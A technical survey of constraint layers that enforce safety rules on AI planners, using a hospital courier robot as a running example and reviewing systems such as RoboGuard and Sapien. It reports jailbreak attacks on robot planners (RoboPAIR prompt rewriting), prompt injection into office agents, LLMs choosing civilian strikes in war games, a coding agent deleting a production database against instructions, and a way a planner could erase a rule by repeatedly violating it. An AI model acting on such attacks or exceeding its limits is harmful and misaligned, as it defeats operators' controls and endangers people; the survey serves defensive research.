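# Enforcing safety policies on generated action plans in simulation and planning systems

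## What a constraint layer on a planner does

A planning system chooses what a robot, a simulated vehicle, a simulated army or a piece of office software does next. Its planner, the part that proposes actions, may be a language model, a controller trained by trial and error, a diffusion model (a network that gradually turns random noise into an output such as a path) or an ordinary search program. All of these sometimes propose actions that the system's operators have forbidden. A constraint layer is a component, separate from the planner's criteria for choosing actions, that keeps such actions out of the plan or blocks their execution.

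The rules that the layer applies form the policy, a term whose meaning varies by field. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, found that security engineers mean formal access rules, application developers mean limits on an agent's workflow, and reinforcement learning researchers often mean the trained model itself. Here, a policy is always a set of rules about forbidden behaviour, not a learned controller.

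### A courier robot and its four rules

A hospital courier robot serves as the running example. It moves along a straight corridor with a charging dock at one end; a ward, a sterile room and a place to disinfect lie along the way. Every step costs one unit of battery, and waiting counts as a step. The hospital has set four rules:

- Rule A: the battery never reaches zero away from the dock.
- Rule B: after a visit to the ward, the robot never enters the sterile room before disinfecting.
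- Rule C: the robot never hands medicine to anyone who is not staff.
- Rule D: every delivery is eventually confirmed.

A state describes the situation at one moment, including how far the robot is from the dock, how much battery it has left, what it is carrying and who is in front of it. An action is one thing the robot can do in a step, such as move, wait, disinfect or hand over a package, and it turns one state into the next. A plan is a list of actions chosen in advance. A trace is the sequence of actions and resulting states, either so far or for the whole run. Rules refer to states and actions through predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the room is sterile" or "the recipient is staff".

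*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) uses the notation of classical planning, which treats a state as a set of true facts. Each action has a precondition, a formula that must hold before the action is possible, and an effect, a function from the old state to the new one. A plan a₀, a₁, …, aₘ that starts in state s₀ yields the states s₀, s₁, …, sₘ₊₁, where each aᵢ has its precondition satisfied in sᵢ and its effect turns sᵢ into sᵢ₊₁. The plan solves the problem if the last state is a goal state. This definition allows a robot to contaminate a sterile room on the way to its goal, so a separate policy is needed to rule out such plans.

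Rules apply to traces, and a plan does not always determine its trace. The plan "Go four steps and hand over the package" produces a trace that complies with Rule C if a nurse is standing at the end of the corridor, but not if a visitor is.

The rules also differ in what they forbid. Rule C forbids an action, handing over medicine, in certain circumstances, so checking it requires only the proposed action and the current state. Rule A forbids any state in which the battery is empty and the distance to the dock is greater than zero, whatever action led there. Rule B forbids a sequence, since visiting the ward and entering the sterile room are each harmless alone and violate the rule only in a certain order.

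A check on Rule B therefore needs a little memory of the past. One extra predicate, "contaminated", is enough. A ward visit makes it true and disinfecting makes it false, so the rule becomes a condition on a single action: do not enter the sterile room while contaminated. Huang and colleagues do the same in a navigation game where the player must visit the corridor before the pantry. They add a predicate that records the corridor visit and make the move into the pantry depend on it. For rules that depend on more of the past, formal languages such as temporal logics can describe the order of events directly.

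### The simulator as world and as prediction

Many planners produce plans that run only in a simulator. A simulator can have two roles, which are easy to confuse. It can stand in for the world, so that the state it returns after an action is treated as what happened. The constraint layer can also use a simulator to predict what an action would do before it takes effect.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran war games in which a language model wrote a short narrative of each day's consequences for the players. Drinkall calls this component the world model, but the set-up used it to generate what happened in the game, not to test orders before they took effect. Sentinel, the framework in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), uses simulation for prediction. It checks the actions of office agents, such as sending e-mails, sharing files and deleting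 threads, by counterfactual simulation on a graph of the organisation's contacts, documents, projects and groups. The paper offers a formal soundness guarantee for this check, but the guarantee covers only what the graph records. If nobody has recorded that a contact now works for a competitor, a simulated e-mail to that contact looks harmless.

The courier robot has the same difficulty with its battery. Suppose the ward is four steps from the dock, each step uses one unit of power, and the robot leaves with ten units. The plan is to go out (four units), hand over the package (one), wait for a reply (two) and come back (four). If the layer's model wrongly assumes that waiting uses no power, it predicts a return with one unit to spare, and the layer approves the plan. The plan actually needs eleven units, so the battery dies one step short of the dock. The layer reasoned correctly from its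 model, in which the plan complies with Rule A. But a proof of compliance holds only for the model, so somebody has to test separately whether the model matches the world.

### What counts as enforcing a rule

Computer scientists divide rules about traces into two basic kinds, using terms that Leslie Lamport introduced to the study of programs in 1977. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at an identifiable point and later steps cannot undo it. Rules A, B and C are safety properties. If the battery hits zero one step from the dock, the violation occurs at that step and remains even if a porter later carries the robot to its charger.

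A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, so no finite trace can violate it. Rule D is a liveness property because a delivery that has gone unconfirmed for an hour may still be confirmed in the next minute. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. "Every delivery is confirmed within twenty steps" is definitely violated if twenty steps pass without a confirmation. Operators usually want the version with the deadline.

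Two standards apply to the layer itself, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) gives the usual definitions. A layer is sound if every trace it lets through satisfies the policy. It is transparent if it leaves every already compliant trace unchanged or replaces it with an equivalent one. For Rule B, a lock that keeps the sterile room shut whenever the robot is contaminated is sound, and it is also transparent if it opens in every other case. A lock that required disinfection before every entry, even if the robot had not visited a ward, would be sound but not transparent, and the robot would waste steps and battery on unnecessary disinfection.

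Each standard is easy to meet alone. A robot that never leaves its dock breaks none of Rules A, B and C, and a layer that approves everything never blocks a compliant trace. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) describes a stricter version of transparency, in which the layer changes behaviour as little as possible even when the trace breaks a rule, and preserves the longest correct stretch at the start of the trace. Under this version, if a robot plans to deliver to the ward and then head straight for the sterile room, the layer should still let it make the ward delivery.

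### Telling a planner the rules

When the planner is a language model, the easiest way to apply a policy is to write it into the prompt. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The rule becomes one more input to a random process, which makes compliant output more likely but does not guarantee it. Baracaldo's main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. An access rule at the database would have blocked the deletion regardless of what the agent had read. Even without an attacker, a missing file or an error page can be enough to lead an agent to take dangerous actions. Attackers can also hide instructions in the material the agent reads.

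Baracaldo accepts prompts as guidance but objects to treating them as enforcement when a firmer method is available. No firmer method exists for some rules, such as "Do not flatter the user", because they have no exact definition and every method of applying them is uncertain.

Drinkall's war games show what language models choose when nobody states the rule. In each run, one model played all six nations in an air war, and on each of fourteen days every nation chose up to three actions, besides messages, from a menu of thirty. Five of the options were strikes on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp, which appear to violate the legal principle that attackers must distinguish civilian from military objects. Drinkall ran each of three models thirty times. At least one civilian strike occurred in 16.7% of the runs with Google's Gemini-2.5, about a third of those with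 OpenAI's GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with Meta's LLaMA-3.1. The runs averaged 0.90, 1.50 and 3.47 civilian strikes respectively, though only the difference between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 was statistically significant. Civilian strikes also became more common as the games went on, with at least one occurring on 2.5% of days from day 1 to day 4 and on 25.3% of days from day 10 to day 14.

These models are old as of October 2026, since GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 came out more than two years ago and Gemini-2.5 more than one. The study's design also limits what the results show. The prompts asked the models to act as if lives depended on their decisions but never stated the law, so the runs show the models' default choices, not whether they would disobey a law they had been given. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall grants may have encouraged aggression.

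A constraint layer could easily prevent all the civilian strikes by deleting five entries from the menu, so that the model could not select them. Strikes on dual-use targets such as ports and power plants, which the models chose about 15 to 17 times per run, are much harder to constrain. Whether they are lawful depends on weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which a list of permitted actions cannot do.

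Huang and colleagues did state each rule, in a sentence averaging about sixteen words. They used two standard planning domains: BlocksWorld, in which an arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and CoinCollector, in which a player walks through rooms to find a coin. For each domain, they wrote a hundred constraints by hand and paired each with one problem. The models wrote plans directly, and a checking program executed each plan against a correct formal description of the problem. The table gives the number of correct plans out of a hundred.

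| Model | BlocksWorld, no constraint | BlocksWorld, one constraint | CoinCollector, no constraint | CoinCollector, one constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 | 59 | 93 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 89 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 27 | 80 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 | 48 | 84 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 47 | 8 | 76 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 96 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 2 | 79 | 36 |

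The average score over the seven settings falls from 66 to 32 in BlocksWorld and from 85 to 45 in CoinCollector. Familiarity with the puzzles seems to have helped the models. When the researchers replaced every name in BlocksWorld with a nonsense word, Gemini-3-Flash solved 88 problems without a constraint but only 25 with one. As of October 2026, the newest models tested (Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) are less than a year old and the oldest (Qwen2.5-32B) is about two years old. Scores for newer models may well fall less.

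The study supports the modest claim that a planner which handles a task well can become unreliable at it once someone adds a plainly worded condition. The halving does not measure how often plans violate constraints, because a plan also counts as wrong if it contains an impossible move or misses the goal, and a few of the constrained problems have no solution. Some of the constraints also forbid nothing and only change the starting position or the goal.

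Neither study compares a stated rule with an enforced one. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) does, using a simulated airline service agent. The agent's instructions always included the airline's policy, but its tools carried out any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. In 78% of the failures with gpt-4o-mini, no tool reported an error. The researchers then added four gates. A gate is a constraint layer that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect. These four were small programs that checked each request against the database and either allowed it or rejected it with a reason. With gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repetition with fresh random seeds gave nearly the same gain. With the newer gpt-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has yet replicated that result.

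One task shows why better prompt wording could not have closed the whole gap. In it, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy does not allow, and an agent that knows the rule may still apply it to the wrong facts. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. It remains unclear whether better wording would have been enough for the tasks without deception, because Reddy and colleagues did not test a more forceful prompt and measured task success rather than the number of violations. Their gates also varied in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 requests, all correctly, but 40 of the 42 requests blocked by the baggage gate were legitimate, which is a failure of transparency.

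### Where a layer can act

A constraint layer can act at three points, the earliest of which is the planning problem itself. For the rule "do not stack block 1 on block 2", Huang and colleagues add a predicate that marks the forbidden pair and a precondition that prevents stacking any marked pair. A search program that respects preconditions then cannot return a plan containing that move. Rule B can be written the same way, with "not contaminated" as a precondition for entering the sterile room.

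Someone still has to write the rule into the problem correctly, because a solver will enforce a wrong rule as readily as the right one. Language models often fail at this too. Huang and colleagues also had the models translate BlocksWorld problems into a formal planning language and left the search to a conventional solver. Gemini-3-Flash scored 97 without a constraint and 60 with one. Its score with a constraint rose to 74 when it first wrote the problem without the constraint and then edited the constraint in.

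A constraint layer can also act during generation. A language model writes its plan one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and constrained decoding removes or reweights the possible next tokens so that the output satisfies the constraint. This requires access to the model's token choices, which not all model providers offer.

The layer's last chance to intervene is just before an action takes effect. A gate at this point works with any planner, even one whose workings nobody can inspect, provided that every action must pass through it. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) evaluates each tool call in microseconds without using a language model. It uses only facts from real tool results and the user's messages, not the agent's own claims. At this stage the layer can check the actual state instead of a forecast made during planning, which helps considerably with Rule C because that rule depends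 on who is standing at the door.

A gate that tests only the next state may act too late to enforce Rule A. Suppose the robot is two steps from the dock with three units of battery, and the proposed action is one more step outward. The gate will allow it because the next state, three steps out with two units left, breaks no rule. But from there, no sequence of actions gets the robot back to the dock in time. Blocking that step requires a shield, which is a constraint layer computed from a model of the environment. A shield permits only actions that keep future compliance possible.

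## How forbidden behaviour is specified

A gate, a shield and a search program can all apply the same rule once someone has written it in a form that a program can check. These forms range from lists of actions to formulas about whole traces. Richer forms describe forbidden behaviour more exactly but are harder to write correctly.

### Lists, arguments and totals

The simplest policy is a list of action names. A deny-list names the actions the planner may not take, and an allow-list names the only actions it may take. Checking an action takes one lookup, but a list treats every use of an action alike. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an office agent with a tool for sending money. The agent needs this tool when its user asks it to refund whoever sent money last week. An allow-list that includes the tool also permits a transfer of any amount to any account.

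Conditions on an action's arguments (details such as the recipient and the amount) are more precise. Rule C is such a condition because it depends on who receives the medicine. In the refund case, nobody knows the right recipient until the agent reads the transaction history, so the condition has to refer to the result of that earlier action. The recipient must be a sender in last week's transactions, and the amount must match.

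Enforcing limits on totals also requires memory, because each action can pass its own check while the sum exceeds the limit. If an agent may transfer at most 500 dollars a day and has already sent 450, it may send another 40 but not another 60. The layer keeps a running total and checks whether the proposed action would push it over the limit.

### Rules about order

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, is the most common formal language for rules about order, such as Rule B. An LTL formula is true or false at each step of a trace. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual grammar, in which p is any predicate:

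φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

The symbols ¬ and ∨ are the ordinary "not" and "or". The other two operators refer to later steps:

- X φ ("next") is true at a step if φ is true at the following step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at a step if ψ is true then or later, and φ is true at every step before that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. The remaining operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") means that φ is true now or at some later step, and G φ ("always") means that it is true now and at every later step. The weak until, φ W ψ, is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. It is true even if ψ never happens, as long as φ stays true. With → for "implies", Rule B becomes:

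G (ward → (¬sterile W disinfect))

Whenever the robot is in the ward, it must stay out of the sterile room from then on until it disinfects. If it never disinfects, it must stay out permanently.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant trace | dock | ward | corridor | disinfect | sterile |
| Violating trace | dock | ward | corridor | sterile | disinfect |

The predicate "ward" is true only at step 1, so the part after the arrow matters only at that step. In the compliant trace, the robot is outside the sterile room at steps 1 and 2 and disinfects at step 3, so the formula is true. In the violating trace, the robot is in the sterile room at step 3 but does not disinfect until step 4, so the formula is false.

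Small changes to the formula change the rule. If the formula used the ordinary "until", a robot that visited the ward and went home without disinfecting would violate the rule, even if it never went near the sterile room. Without the outer "always", the requirement would not apply again after each ward visit.

Standard LTL describes traces that never end. Robots and software agents finish their runs, so many systems use a variant that applies the same symbols to finite traces. As *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) explains, a program can compile any such formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. On a finite trace, "eventually" means "before the run ends", so a layer can partly enforce rules like Rule D. In an example from *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and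 colleagues, 2023), a household agent tried to stop after putting a book on a shelf, and the layer refused because the agent still had to visit the television.

LTL has no counter, which makes limits on totals awkward to express. Yang and colleagues translate "you can visit hallway at most three times" into a formula that spells out each entry and exit up to a fourth visit, then negates that pattern. A limit of thirty visits would need a formula about ten times as long, while an ordinary program would need only one variable to keep count.

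### Rules about measured quantities

LTL deals in predicates that are true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds comparisons of measured quantities and time limits on the operators. Take the courier's trip to the ward, in which the robot is away from the dock from step 1 to step 10 and returns at step 11. Rule A for this trip is:

G[1,10] (battery ≥ 1)

This means that the battery holds at least one unit at every step from 1 to 10. STL also gives each trace a score, usually called its robustness, which measures how far the trace is from the boundary between compliance and violation. For a comparison such as battery ≥ 1, the score at one step is battery − 1. "Always" takes the smallest score in the interval and "eventually" the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

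The battery is lowest at step 10. If the robot left the dock with ten units, it has none left by then, and the score is −1. If it started with twelve units, the score is +1, and with fifteen it is +4. A trace satisfies the rule if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. With a score of +1, one unexpected step would use up the whole margin. A planner can search for traces with higher scores, which it could not do with only a yes-or-no result.

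Suppose the hospital also wants the robot to stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and the robot comes no closer than 0.8 metres on the twelve-unit trip, a margin of 0.3. The score for both rules together is the smaller of 1 and 0.3. But the first number is in battery units and the second is in metres, so comparing them means little unless the designer has put them on a common scale.

### Rules for planners and for tools

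The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard input format for many search-based planners. Its third version, PDDL3, lets an author attach constraints on the whole trajectory to a planning problem. Rule B and a twenty-step version of Rule D for a single delivery look like this:

```
(:constraints (and
  (always (not (and (in-sterile-room) (contaminated))))
  (within 20 (confirmed))))
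```

PDDL3 does not allow one temporal operator inside another, so an author cannot copy the LTL formula for Rule B directly. The constraint above uses the extra predicate "contaminated" instead. PDDL3's built-in form `(sometime-before (in-sterile-room) (disinfected))` does not express Rule B, because it only requires the robot to have disinfected at some time before any visit to the sterile room. It would block a robot that had not disinfected, even if it had never been near the ward, and it would allow a robot that disinfected in the morning to go straight from the ward to the sterile room in the afternoon.

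For software agents, rules often depend on where information came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write them in Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from recorded ones. One of their rules stops an agent from leaking secrets under the influence of a malicious document:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
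```

The layer blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation, has been influenced by untrusted input, and carries sensitive data. Further rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" labels from each event to everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

### Defaults and conflicts

A policy rarely mentions every possible action, so it needs a default. In the scheme Palumbo and colleagues use, the layer blocks an action if any rule derives "deny". If no rule derives "deny" and at least one derives "allow", the action goes ahead. If no rule derives either, the operator's default applies. A gap in the rules therefore lets a forbidden action through under default-allow, which is a failure of soundness, or blocks a legitimate action under default-deny, which is a failure of transparency.

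Missing facts raise the same choice as missing rules. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. An author could write Rule C as "deny the handover if the recipient is not on the staff list" or as "deny the handover if the recipient is on the visitor list". The two versions give the same result for anyone on exactly one of the lists. For someone on neither list, the staff-list version denies the handover of medicine and the visitor-list version allows it, even though the operator has not changed the default.

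Rules can also conflict. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that robots must stay where they are while a fire alarm sounds. The alarm goes off when the courier is four steps from the dock with four units of battery. Moving breaks the new rule, and waiting even one step makes a violation of Rule A unavoidable. Letting "deny" override "allow" doesn't resolve the conflict, because both rules are prohibitions and the robot has no permitted action left. The hospital has to rank the rules in advance. If the alarm rule ranks higher, the robot waits and its battery runs out.

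PDDL3 lets an author mark constraints as preferences, which a plan may violate, and attach a penalty to each violation. The planner then minimises the total penalty, so enough minor preferences can outweigh a major one, which cannot happen under a strict ranking.

Some systems resolve conflicts by dropping rules. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a language model reviews a planner's past runs and writes LTL rules against wasteful actions, such as crafting a second wooden pickaxe in Minecraft. Experts write the safety rules separately. When the rules together exclude every action, the system falls back on a minimal hand-written set. It also deletes a rule once the planner has tried to break it more than a fixed number of times. This is tolerable for rules against waste, but if a designer applied it to safety rules, a planner could remove a rule by repeating the forbidden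 request.

### Turning sentences into formulas

Hospital managers and airline staff write their rules in sentences. Somebody has to turn these into formulas, and many recent systems give the job to a language model. Yang and colleagues call theirs a "safety chip", because a designer can plug it into an existing robot agent. Take one of their sentences, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". The translation has four steps:

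1. The language model picks out the phrases that refer to things: pie, fish and fridge.
2. It ties each phrase to an item in a fixed vocabulary. In this example, "fish" becomes the object salmon and "fridge" becomes the object freezer.
3. It replaces the phrases with letters, which gives "Don't pick up A before putting B in C", and translates this template into ¬is_grabbed(A) U is_in(B, C).
4. It puts the objects back in place of the letters.

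The method translates each rule into a separate formula and joins the formulas with "and". An expert then checks them. During a run, an automaton built from the formulas tracks the agent's actions. The layer blocks any action that would violate a rule and returns an explanation so that the agent can plan again.

Translating the pie sentence into a formula required two decisions that the sentence did not settle. The formula restricts the pie until the salmon is in the freezer, and other fish do not count. It also uses the ordinary "until" operator, which requires the robot to put the salmon away eventually, even if nobody wants the pie. In a longer example, Yang and colleagues translate sentences of the same form with "weak until", which does not impose that requirement.

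The chip was tested in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on 20 tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules concerned only the order in which the agent entered four rooms. The other used seven predicates, such as "is open" and "is switched on", in homes with about 105 objects each. A run counted as safe if the agent never entered a state the rules excluded, and as successful if it reached the goal.

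| Set-up | Rooms: safe | Rooms: successful | Objects: safe | Objects: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 54% | 100% | 62% | 96% |
| Safety chip, formulas unreviewed | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

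Mistranslation accounts for the difference between the last two rows. It lowers safety, and it also lowers success because wrong formulas block legitimate actions. The perfect score in the last row is not very surprising, because the expert-approved formulas define what counts as safe and the simulator supplies the true state of every object. The language model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes unaided.

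Outside a simulator, a system has to determine whether a predicate such as "is open" is true of a particular fridge. Yang and colleagues also tested the chip on a Spot robot, with two tasks and up to ten rules. The agent was safe in every run with the chip, compared with 34% of runs when it had the rules in its prompt instead. They gave the systems access to the states of the objects and assumed that the robot had no mechanical failures, so the test measured planning under many rules but not how well the robot's sensors could determine whether a predicate was true.

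### Adapting general rules to a scene: RoboGuard

The safety chip needs rules about specific objects, but a designer who wants to say only "do not harm anyone" cannot list in advance every person and drill a robot will come across. RoboGuard, a system for robots with language-model planners, generates the specific rules while the robot works (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*).

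Before deployment, a designer gives RoboGuard some general rules and a description of the robot's commands. During a run, it also receives the robot's map, a graph of the regions the robot can reach and the objects it has seen. A language model separate from the planner takes each general rule in turn, reasons about what it means for the current map, and writes an LTL formula. This model never sees the user's prompt, so a malicious user cannot argue with it. In one scene with a person, a drill and a doorway, it produced three formulas:

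- G ¬goto(person_1), because moving to the person could cause a collision.
- G ¬inspect(drill_1), because the drill could serve as a weapon.
- G (goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)), because the robot should not block the doorway.

In the next step, which Ravichandran and colleagues call control synthesis, RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and", compiles them into an automaton, and runs the planner's proposed actions through it. If the automaton accepts the plan, the plan goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the procedure returns the safety formula instead. The printed algorithm therefore keeps either the whole plan or none of it, although the paper describes the result as following the user's preferences as far as safety permits. The algorithm guarantees that its output satisfies the generated formulas, whatever the planner proposed.

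In the tests, the planner and the rule-writing model both ran on GPT-4o. The general rules were to respect privacy, physically harm no one and stay away from hazardous areas. The researchers chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, finding the worst place for a bomb and colliding with a person, and phrased each in ten ways. They tried all 70 prompts in small indoor, large indoor and outdoor settings with randomly altered maps, for a total of 210 trials per attack. Their strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model uses a judge model's scores to keep rewriting a prompt until the robot's planner complies.

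| Attack | Harmful plans carried out, without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the generated rules | – | 3.8% |
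| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

The main result, a fall from 92% to below 2.5%, applies to attacks prepared in advance. An attacker who can see inside the system succeeds about twice as often, which is still a small fraction of the unguarded rate. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts before the researchers added RoboGuard and with none afterwards. The guarded robot also completed all ten safe tasks, both in simulation and in reality. These tasks only involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they provide little evidence of how often RoboGuard would block legitimate work in a busier setting.

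In a further experiment in the office-building setting, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the rule-writing model had to produce formulas without reasoning first, and to 25.7% when its output was also more random. The automaton check was the same throughout, and Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that the extra failures came from worse formulas.

Even the doorway formula, presented as a good example, does not match the reasoning behind it. In the model's reasoning, the robot must leave the doorway immediately, but the formula requires only that some later action be something other than "go to the doorway". Because the predicate describes an action and not the robot's position, a robot that went to the doorway and then inspected a shelf from there would comply while still blocking the exit.

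RoboGuard's rules also depend on the map. In one trial, a user told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard had no rule protecting them and let the robot explore. When the robot's sensors detected a person, RoboGuard added a rule protecting that person and blocked the collision. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no basis for that rule.

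### A policy for each task: Sapien

RoboGuard's general rules stay the same for every request. But which actions are legitimate for a general-purpose office agent depends on the request. For example, it may send money when asked to issue a refund, but not when asked to summarise an inbox. Sapien, from Tiffany and colleagues at Google, therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. Sapien gives this model only the user's request and the tool documentation, not e-mails or web pages, where attackers can plant instructions.

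A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, and the layer denies everything else. The policy can specify the order of calls, allow alternatives and repetition, and let independent subtasks interleave. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", it requires the agent to read the invoice list first, fixes the vendor as Acme, and permits only an amount that appears on the invoice the agent has read. Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list", depend on content the agent has not yet read. The policy then permits only fetching that content and leaves a gap, which the language model fills once the content has arrived. Where no exact test exists, a condition can depend on a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question.

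Tiffany and colleagues measured security by assuming that an attacker had full control of the agent and checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a stricter test than planting malicious text and counting how often an agent acts on it. They compared Sapien with a simple allow-list of tools, also written by a language model for each task. AgentDojo consists of short office tasks. Toolathlon has longer ones, and its attacks mostly abuse tools that the task needs.

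| Test | Attacks ruled out by allow-list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon subset, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Agents restricted by Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents. Depending on the model, they finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. On the Toolathlon subset, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 for unrestricted agents. The main drawback is the time needed to write the policy, which was 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, even though most of those tasks need only a few steps.

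Over four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a report that the agent was supposed to write. Others were possible because the generated policy was looser than necessary. These made up 1.8% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon, where a policy might name the right folder but not the right file. Some policies were also too strict. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the database had "London Luxury".

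Tiffany and colleagues argue that current models can write such policies without a human author or reviewer. Their results support this for defending against hijacked agents, where even an imperfect policy is far better than none. But enforcement only ensures that the agent follows the generated policy, and because each request gets a new policy, nobody is likely to notice a mistake before it takes effect.

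### When the formal rule is the wrong rule

Suppose a language model translates Rule B as ¬sterile W disinfect, leaving out the ward and the outer "always". Like the ready-made PDDL3 constraint, this formula imposes nothing after the first disinfection, so the layer would let the robot go straight from the ward into the sterile room for the rest of the day. Every trace would come with a valid proof of compliance with the wrong rule. *FOL-Proof* (2026), a study of translation into logic, makes the general point that handing the reasoning to a formal solver moves the language model's errors to the translation stage and does not eliminate them.

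Dangerous mistranslations are common enough to matter. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the errors in a set of translations that language models got wrong. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23 cases the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement, an error that makes an enforcement layer unsound. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examines 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one example, GPT-4o read "unless" as a simple negation, when the requirement meant that a restriction lasts until some condition occurs.

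The usual safeguard is human review. The safety chip depends on it, and Yang and colleagues justify this with evidence that experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. But checking can still be unreliable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether STL rules would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. The participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, and most of their answers were wrong when the rules allowed the team to lose. Presenting the rules in English did not measurably help. People who knew formal methods scored higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

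That task is harder than comparing a formula with a sentence, because it involves every plan that the rules allow. But even reading LTL is difficult. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a user study in which 20 people with a technical education answered 65.0% of questions about standard formulas correctly, and the researchers had already excluded respondents who did badly. Splitting each specification into levels raised the figure to 86.3%.

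Software can reduce how much people have to read. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that translates each formal rule back into English, compares it with the original sentence, and sends suspicious cases to a person before enforcement begins. People may miss mistakes that the system doesn't flag. For instance, the faulty version of Rule B translates back as "do not enter the sterile room before disinfecting", which a hasty reader could mistake for the original. Another system, *interwhen* (2026), produces machine-checked proofs that its rule-checking programs are correct, but the proofs only show that the programs match a specification that a language model also wrote.

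A second safeguard is to generate many translations and keep the one on which most agree. Formulas that look different can mean the same thing, so the vote has to count equivalent formulas together. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) groups translations in this way to select training examples for a smaller model, and the robot planner SELP chooses its formulas by such a vote. Voting removes occasional slips but not misreadings that most of the translations share. Some misreadings persist, such as the error with "unless", which appeared again when the researchers used a different translation tool. *FOL-Proof* avoids this problem by comparing each translation with a separate grammatical analysis that follows fixed rules. When the comparison is inconclusive, it returns no result, so a person still has to check some sentences.

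People can also judge examples instead of formulas. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates passages of a driving code, averaging 273 words, into formulas. It then generates a shortest trace that violates the formula and asks three people whether the trace also violates the text. This is much easier than reading the formula, but agreement on one trace does not show that the formula is right about other traces. The two traces used above to check Rule B have the same weakness, because the faulty formula accepts the compliant trace and rejects the violating one, as the correct formula does.

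A better test uses traces on which the candidates disagree. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a procedure that compiles two formulas into automata, combines them into a single automaton that accepts only the traces on which they differ, and shows the user such a trace. Either answer from the user eliminates one of the formulas. For the two versions of Rule B, a suitable trace is ward, disinfect, sterile room, ward, sterile room. The faulty formula accepts this trace, but anyone who understands the rule will reject it.

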